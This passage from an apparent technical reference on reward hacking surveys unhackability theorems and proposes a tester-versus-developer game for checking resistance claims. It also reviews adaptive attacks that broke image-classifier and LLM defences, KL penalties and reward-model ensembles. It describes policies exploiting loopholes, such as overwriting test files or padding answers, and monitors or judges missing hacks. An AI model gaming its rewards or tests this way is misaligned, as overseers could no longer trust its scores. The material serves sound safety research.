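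The same construction works against nearly any proxy. Cleaning everything is best under both rewards and cleaning nothing is worst, so choosing randomly between them, with the right probabilities, gives any score in between. The kitchen policy is a third of the way up the true scale but at the bottom of the proxy scale. A policy that cleans everything with probability one sixth, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores halfway between those two positions on both scales. It is therefore worse than the kitchen policy under the true reward but better under the proxy. The construction fails only if the proxy puts every policy at the same point on its scale as the true reward does. This argument assumes that a policy can make one random choice and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the harder case, in which the policy chooses afresh at every step.

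Their theorem covers all stochastic policies in any finite environment. Language models are stochastic policies because they sample their words. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. Skalse points out in a plain-language summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that restricting attention to policies near the starting model does not avoid this result. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains every small variation on at least one of them.

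Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original proof missed. Skalse doubts that the result helps much in practice, because the proof works by changing the true reward very slightly. However, a guarantee can be easy to get when the list is short enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward.

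The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the definition counts a bad pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue solving it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that hackability does not show whether the trained policy is good or bad.

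Still, the theorem means that a developer cannot promise that an imperfect reward is safe for every policy and any amount of optimization. A resistance claim has to name a limited class of loopholes, policies or training budgets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) roughly divides loopholes into those where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing and those where the environment lets the model bypass the task. A useful claim would name a narrower class, such as "coding tasks in which the model can write to its test files."

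Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee with limits of this sort. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r in the situations a reference policy visits. The true reward then improves on the reference policy's by at least

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where P is the trained policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behavior has moved from the reference policy's. (The formula measures rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average.) With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. If χ² grows to 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the policy may have become worse. The guarantee does not apply at all if the policy does things the reference policy never does, and many hacks are of that kind.

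### A game for training methods

The game below is this reference's own proposal. It is most similar to the one in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), where an attacker corrupts an AI system's training data or prompts and wins if the system gives an unacceptable answer. Villa and colleagues subtract the system's failure rate without an attacker, and they separately require the system to perform well without one. The game below borrows both ideas but is about what ordinary training does with a flawed reward.

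A developer makes the resistance claim, a tester tries to refute it, and an independent referee runs the training and measures the true score.

1. The developer publishes the method in full. The claim names the environments, loopholes and starting models it covers, the number of answers the policy may write in training, and the number of attempts the tester gets. It also sets a maximum advantage and a minimum usefulness, both defined below.
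2. The tester picks any environment in the class that has a loophole and makes a second copy with only the loophole closed.
3. The tester sets any conditions the claim leaves open, such as the difficulty of the problems or the number of answers per problem. The tester may not alter the method or add a reward for hacking.
4. The referee trains the model with the method and the loophole open, without the method and the loophole open, and without the method and the loophole closed. The last of these is the loophole-free baseline. Each version gets several seeds.
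5. During training, the method may use the proxy reward, the model's answers and the model's internal activity. It may not use the true score, a description of the loophole or the closed copy, unless the claim declares this.
6. The referee gives the trained models new problems with the loophole open, counts hacks by the same rule for all of them, and measures their true scores.
7. The tester studies the results and tries again until the budget runs out.

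The tester's advantage is

hack rate with the method and the loophole open − hack rate of the loophole-free baseline

The baseline's hack rate may be above zero because the model learned to hard-code answers before this training began, or because the referee's rule mislabels some honest answers. The training method causes neither problem. The referee tests the baseline with the loophole open because a model cannot succeed at a hack that the environment blocks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses the same kind of control, training comparison models in a copy of its coding environment with all known vulnerabilities patched.

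A method that stops the model from learning anything would have an advantage near zero, as the all-zeros cipher does. The second measure, usefulness, is the share of honest improvement that survives:

(true score with the method − true score before training) / (true score of the baseline − true score before training)

Suppose the model solves 20% of problems before training, the baseline solves 40%, and the model trained with the method solves 37%. The method has kept 17 of the 20 points that the baseline gained, so its usefulness is 85%. Suppose also that the hack rates are 80% without the method, 12% with it and 2% for the baseline. The method has cut the tester's advantage from 78 points to 10. That is a large improvement, but an advantage of 10 points still refutes a claim that set the limit at 5.

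A training method can reduce hacking but also worsen performance on the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares four interventions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to hack. All four brought hacking below 20%, but only reward penalties and filtering hacks out of the earlier training data preserved task performance. The interventions also relied on different kinds of access to the true reward or to labels of which answers were hacks, so step 5 requires developers to declare such access.

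Some environments cannot measure usefulness. *Shallow Beliefs* uses 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. This makes hacking easy to detect, but training on these problems cannot show whether a method preserves honest learning, because correct programs fail the tests.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) come close to the proposed design in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They compare each protected model with the model before training, an unprotected model and a loophole-free baseline, using ten seeds throughout. They report hacking and task performance side by side. They also count a coding run as hacking if the share of correct answers falls below half the starting model's, so a method that ruins the model's performance doesn't count as preventing hacking. Reporting each run separately also matters, because an average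 hack rate of 10% could mean that hacking occurs occasionally in every run or constantly in one run out of ten.

Researchers should also state whether their claim covers hacks during training or only afterwards. Inoculation prompting, for example, is mainly meant to improve the finished model.

As in cryptography, resistance is measured by the largest advantage any tester could reach within the budget. Experiments can only give a lower bound on that advantage, because a cleverer tester may reach 60 points even if the best so far has reached 10.

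### The optimizer and the tester

In this game, a method must withstand both the optimizer and a tester. The optimizer reinforces whatever scores well and uses no information about the method. The tester knows the method in detail and looks for conditions in which training will lead the model to exploit the loophole, but cannot write the hack into the model's answers.

Resistance to reward hacking is worth testing separately against a deliberate search for flaws and against ordinary training. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does both for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. It first searches for inputs that fool these models. It then trains a small Qwen model with ordinary GRPO on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, tracking both the reward and the real accuracy. A deliberate search can find flaws that training would never reach, so the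 second experiment is needed to show which flaws matter in practice.

Relying on the optimizer alone has the opposite problem. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack them only very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Without such a prompt, almost any training method would have seemed to resist hacking. Step 4 includes an unprotected run for this reason. If the model does not hack in that run, a low hack rate with the method is not evidence that the method works, and the tester should change the conditions.

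How far a tester may go to elicit hacks is open to dispute. Priming the model, by asking for hacks or first fine-tuning it on examples of them, makes a loophole much easier to find. Wong and colleagues warn that priming may change how well results transfer to other environments, and they built theirs so that hacking emerges without it. A developer could fairly object that a model told to hack is not the model they train. But a more capable model may find the same hack without being told. The best solution is to specify in the claim whether it covers primed models. If it does not, a hack by a primed model does not refute the claim, but it is a sign that the method may fail once a policy discovers the loophole by itself.

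### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

The referee in the chosen-plaintext game flipped the coin, so always knows whether the attacker answered correctly. A referee of training often lacks that certainty. Villa and colleagues assume a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers but state that nobody can implement it. In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, a model answers patients' medical questions, and the measure of real performance is agreement with a physician's reference answer, which is a reasonable but indirect measure of good advice. Testers can therefore play the game best on tasks such as coding, with loopholes they planted themselves. Extending a result to medical advice or long research projects requires assuming that hacking works similarly there.

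Cryptographers can also increase security easily by lengthening a key, since each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. Bellare and colleagues note that designers can make up for an inefficient reduction by choosing a larger security parameter, such as a longer key. Developers of training methods can use a bigger monitor or a heavier penalty, but nobody knows a rule for how much harder this makes hacking. Too heavy a penalty may also stop the model from learning the task.

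The loss of reductions matters more. The security of counter mode rests on AES, which cryptographers have attacked for decades. Any competent coding model can overwrite a test file, so there is no comparable hard problem to rely on, and the only obstacle is that the policy may not try. Villa and colleagues prove that a system in which one model proposes answers and another filters them is secure if both models are. The proof helps organize a design, but it assumes that the AI models are secure, which is as uncertain as the security of the whole system.

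Finally, attacks succeed far more often in machine learning than in cryptography or computer security. Carlini compared the three fields half-jokingly in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a talk about image classifiers. Cryptographers expect attacks to succeed at a rate of 2^−128 and call a scheme broken at 2^−127. For computer systems, the figures are 2^−32 and 2^−20. In machine learning, an attack that works half the time is normal, and researchers call a defence broken when the attack always works.

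A low hack rate also protects a training method less than it would a cipher, because training repeats and reinforces successful hacks. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, the policy writes 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. A hack with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 per answer would appear about ten times even if that probability never rose, and an update could reinforce it each time. A hack with a probability of 1 in 2^55 would almost certainly never appear, but no tester could sample enough answers to confirm a rate that low.

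## Image-classifier defences that failed adaptive attacks

Machine-learning researchers have already tried to copy cryptographers' habit of publicly attacking each other's work, using image classifiers, which are models that assign a photograph to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Defending these models is a much simpler problem than reward hacking, and everyone agrees on what counts as a successful attack. Even so, in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

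### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In one well-known case, a classifier recognized a tabby cat in a photograph with 88% confidence, but labelled the same photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence after a change that people could hardly see.

Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may usually change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right under attacks within that limit. For an ordinary classifier, this is about zero.

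The standard attack adjusts the image in much the same way that training adjusts the model. Training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The attacker instead computes how to change each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this up to several hundred times. Developers of defences usually claim "white-box" robustness, which means robustness against an attacker who has the model's full code and parameters.

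### Hidden gradients

Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed without proof that their defences resisted white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested all nine defences. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

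One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each color value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. A tiny change to a pixel therefore usually has no effect, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But slightly larger changes that move many pixels to a different level still fool the model as easily as they would without the encoding.

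Thermometer encoding had a robust accuracy of 50% against an attack built by its developers. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the real encoding but replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The developers had also reported 80% for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The combined model had trained against the developers' weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

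Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. Its developers called an attack covering many more choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over many random choices.

A tester can look for signs that a defence is hiding gradients. One sign is that an attacker who knows less about the model does better than one who knows more. For example, images made to fool a different model cut the accuracy of the combined thermometer defence to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Another sign is that an attack fails even with no limit on its changes. Such an attack can replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed, and a failure means something is wrong with the attack. Similarly, a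 training method can appear to resist reward hacking only because the policy never happened to try a hack.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that developers must test their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with full knowledge of the particular defence.

### When developers attack their own defences

By 2020 most developers were following this advice, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave detailed guidance on how to do so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences with varied approaches from recent conference papers and got past all of them. Carlini (2020) reports in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that ten of the thirteen papers had already tried an adaptive attack. Some of the defences kept part of their robust accuracy, but most were no better than a baseline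 model. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

One of these defences trained several models to differ in their wrong answers, so that a single altered image would be less likely to fool them all. Its developers reported 48% robust accuracy under a limit of about 2.5 instead of 8. They had run many attacks, but three were nearly identical and took only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues then made these changes, one after another:

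1. Tripling the size of each step cut accuracy to 26%.
2. Taking 250 steps cut it to 10%.
3. Attacking each image three times cut it to 7%.
4. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, cut it to 5%.
5. Repeating that attack on the remaining images cut it to 0%.

None of these changes required a new idea. A tester who stopped after the first change would have reported that the defence still worked on a quarter of the images.

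Another defence used one detector per class to reject altered images. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to hold, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the developers had tested it with an attack that was partly directed at detectors it did not need to fool. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

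Carlini demonstrated the simplest break in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The target was a defence published at a top computer security conference. The developers' own attack had raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to nearly 100% instead of lowering it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character, a sign, and accuracy fell to 5%.

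In a 2020 post, Carlini blames incentives as well as a lack of skill. Developers who spend six months on a defence and then break it have nothing to publish. Each big conference also received between 50 and 100 papers on such defences, more than the few qualified reviewers could check. Developers of methods against reward hacking have the same incentive not to break their own work.

Repeating an attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough to test a new one, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argued that people must design each attack by hand. AI agents have since weakened that argument. In the conference version of Carlini's *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 37% of defences as implemented in their developers' original code, and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. The models included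 Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so current agents would probably break more.

### The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It then combines class predictions from many layers of the network, using a voting rule that limits how much any one layer can affect the result. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard automated set of four attacks, and it kept most of its accuracy. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat", as had been seen with earlier robust models.

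Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from the developers' code and attacked it again. They found that the voting rule was hiding the gradient, so they designed their altered images against a copy of the model that averaged the votes, then tried those images on the original model. In the table, each row from the fourth onwards adds a change to the attack in the row above. CIFAR-100 is a harder collection with 100 classes.

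| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Basic gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at the copy that averages votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The evaluation used only 100 images, but results varied by only a few points between runs, too little to explain the gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. A developer who relied on the standard tool would have overstated the defence's accuracy more than fivefold.

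The first version of this attack appeared to reduce accuracy almost to zero, but Fort found a bug in it, described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8 from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160. Zhang and colleagues fixed the bug and now check the size of every change with a separate program. The results above come from the corrected attack. For a stronger version of the defence, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100.

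Fort also showed a lecture audience two images altered within the limit. Given a short list of classes, most listeners made the same mistakes as the model, such as calling a house a road. Whether such an image should count as a successful attack is debatable. Anyone testing a training method likewise has to check both the attack code and the rule for counting a hack.

### The defences that survived

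Adversarial training has held up in part. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the version they tested, and later models are better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, whose robust accuracy averages 53%. The best one gets 93.6% of ordinary images right, but only 75.3% after an attacker makes small changes to them. It is also less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended classifier, which gets 99.5% right. In the talk to alignment researchers, Carlini said that progress had been roughly linear up to 2020 and then levelled off.

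Certified defences come with a proof. One kind calculates how far any change within the limit could move the classifier's scores. If the right class always stays ahead, no attack within the limit can succeed. Another kind, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, perhaps a thousand, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn the result. This guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

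These guarantees cover only changes of the stated type and size. Athalye and colleagues did not test the two provable defences at ICLR 2018, so the evidence for those two comes from their proofs rather than from failed attacks. Reward hacking has no obvious equivalent of the size limit, because nobody has a way to measure the size of a loophole as a tester can measure a change to a pixel.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

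Defences for language models have a similar record. In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 recent ones, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack.

Carlini warned the alignment researchers that their goal is harder to define than an image classifier's, which is only to return the right label. Nobody can write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Claims are also harder to check. Carlini can find out in two days whether an image defence works, but doubts anyone knows how to do this for a language model.

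*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an opinion paper on attacks against language models, describes one way that tests of defences fail. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can then get a near-perfect score, because the judge misses the same bad answers as the filter. The same could happen to a training method that uses a monitor, if a similar model later counts the hacks. Some researchers argue that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see barely any improvement in the worst case. They recommend working on narrow, precisely defined problems.

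Coding tasks with planted loopholes are of that kind, but checking a claim about them is still slow because each new attack on a training method requires at least one training run. By contrast, an attacker can try thousands of altered images on a finished classifier.

After the talk, Adam Gleave asked about the view that text will be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be, because an image can contain a million continuously varying numbers, while a prompt may have only a thousand words. But researchers who solved this easier problem might be unable to tell that they had. The number of possible texts is also still enormous, since 1,000 items, each chosen from 100,000 options, can form 10^5,000 different sequences.

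Carlini argues that an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone trying to make a model fail cannot do it, the failure will not happen by chance either. This is his answer to another objection, that a worst-case test may be too strict because an optimizer is not a malicious attacker.

This is a good reason to use adversarial tests, even though they can find failures that ordinary training would never reach. But the argument holds only if the tester searches at least as well as the optimizer, and a person who tries ten ideas may not.

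## KL penalties and reward-model ensembles

Two of the earliest resistance claims for language models concerned reward models trained on human preferences. The first was that a KL penalty keeps training safe, because a policy that stays near its starting model keeps writing the kind of answers the reward model can judge. The second was that developers can score each answer with several reward models and combine the scores cautiously, so that no single model's mistake earns a high reward. Researchers found the limits of both claims mostly by optimizing harder, measuring the true score as they went, and reading what the policies wrote, rather than by designing attacks.

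### A large reward model as the true score

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. Their experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
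3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those marks.
4. The researchers optimized a policy against one of the small models, the proxy, and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score is the true score by definition here, so the researchers could measure it cheaply on any answer.

They optimized in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any parameters. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard algorithm at the time.

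One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top choice was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single prompts vary erratically, but the averages follow smooth curves. As n increases, the average proxy score keeps rising while the average gold score rises at first and then falls, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

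Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each gold curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores are

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Both numbers depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

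If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 2.5², or 6.25. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, strictly an upper bound, is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 1,400. At n = 60,000, the gold score falls to 1.16. It returns to zero, the starting model's score, at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n. Its gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with separate values of α and β.

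Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimization. A larger policy did not make it worse, but they compared only two policy sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tried several penalties in a separate experiment. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A larger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. At any distance, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

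The KL penalty did not improve the best gold score the policy could reach. A developer can use the penalty to stop near that peak, but needs a true score to know where it is.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after the extra length stops helping. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Selecting answers whose proxy reward is 2 points higher then still raises the average gold score, though only by 1 point.

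### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how often the starting model's answers receive an extremely high reward by mistake. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, the probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. If they are heavy-tailed, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are still rare but much more likely than with light tails.

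With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain as much proxy reward as it likes at almost no KL cost:

1. Choose a very high reward t. The starting model writes answers above t with a tiny probability p, and nearly all of them owe their reward to an error.
2. Change the policy so that it writes such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.
3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, because rewards above t now occur in a share 10/t of answers.
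4. The KL divergence is about (10/t) · log((10/t)/p).
5. Choose a larger t. The factor 10/t shrinks, and with heavy tails log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero.
6. The average true value hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. (This step assumes that the true value itself is light-tailed.)

The table applies step 4 to a heavy tail with p = 1/t³ and a light tail with p = e^(−t).

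| Reward threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 10.0 |

With the KL coefficient β set to 0.1, the penalty on the second row's policy for reaching 10 points of proxy reward is 0.00025 if the tail is heavy and 1 if it is light. The target of 10 points was arbitrary, and the same steps work for a million points.

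The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about capping the divergence, since a policy at the cap can still increase its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, rules out this particular failure.

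Evidence from Kwa and colleagues suggests that real reward models mostly have light tails. They examined two open models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's rewards for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings had light tails. Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are reassuring about two small models from several years ago, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

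If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why gold scores fell in Gao's experiment. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. They therefore suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on the true value. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large random errors on middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the answers with the highest proxy scores would mostly be middling ones with large positive errors.

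Wang and colleagues describe the KL penalty as still part of the standard recipe for training on human preferences. But Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why that recipe has worked as well as it has.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the policy on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the starting model. A setting, again called β, controls how far the policy can move from that model.

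DPO also over-optimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than one from the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Models with a loose KL limit (small β) did best after only about a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human readers, but the models never trained on its judgments, so they could not have learned to exploit its mistakes.

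### Several reward models at once

In 2023 Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles "practically" eliminate over-optimization for best-of-n. They repeated Gao's design with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data, and differed only in the random seed of the final training stage.

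They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes answers on which the models disagree

Neither of the two cautious combinations showed over-optimization up to n = 12,500, but the plain mean still over-optimized when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

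The result for reinforcement learning was weaker. The cautious combinations reduced over-optimization with PPO, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reproduced the rise and fall in Gao's results, using open models. In its experiments, one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models and used less compute.

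Two months after Coste's paper, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model make the same mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members all came from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

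Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In one best-of-n test on summaries, policies beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, however, some policies still over-optimized the reward. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data detected this less often than a general language model that had not seen the data, probably because the larger reward model shared some of the smaller ones' mistakes.

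Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the policies' answers had changed. They found five hacks that even the separately pretrained ensembles rewarded:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original posts.
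- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details contains fewer errors.

An invented example shows why cautious ways of combining reward-model scores miss such hacks. Three reward models score three answers, and the last column gives each answer's mean score minus half the variance of its scores.

| Answer | True score | Three reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
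|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3 | 3.2, 2.8, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 10.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | −7.1 |
| Long, padded list | 1 | 4.6, 4.2, 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Only the first model scores the off-topic answer too high. That answer beats the correct one on the mean but scores below it under both cautious combinations. All three models overscore the padded list by about the same amount, so there is no disagreement to penalize and it wins under every rule. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general result that independent errors cancel out as an ensemble grows, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges on the one that is best under the biased reward.

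The two groups' results are compatible because their experiments differed. Coste's claim for best-of-n covered synthetic labels and a limited amount of optimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human raters. When a gold model supplies both the labels and the true score, the experiment can't detect bias in the labels, because that bias counts as correct. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged this limit of their design. With human raters, a reward model can learn a slight, unintended preference for long summaries, which a policy can then amplify.

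### How far the data allow a policy to move

In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

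σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Increasing K beyond the logarithm does not raise this limit, and it risks over-optimization.

With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the useful range of KL divergence ends at about 8.7. Ten times as much data extends it only to 11.0 and raises the limit on the gain by about 12%.

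The experiments also showed slow growth. As Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score rose roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for the square root of M. Log M fit almost as well. The result gives developers a rough way to set a KL budget from the size of their dataset. However, the experiments used best-of-n and an idealized calculation instead of actual reinforcement learning, and they did not use human preferences.

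### Penalties on where a policy ends up

A KL penalty on each choice has another weakness when an agent acts over many steps. Changing one decision may be enough to take the agent into situations its starting model would never have entered. If it then chooses as the starting model would in those situations, it incurs no further penalty.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, proposes penalizing changes in the policy's occupancy instead, meaning how often it visits each situation and what it does there. Like the guarantee by Liu and colleagues, the method assumes that the proxy reward is correlated with the true reward. The paper counts a policy as hacking if optimizing a correlated proxy makes its true reward lower than the reference policy's. In every environment they tested, occupancy penalties led to higher true rewards than penalties on individual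 choices.

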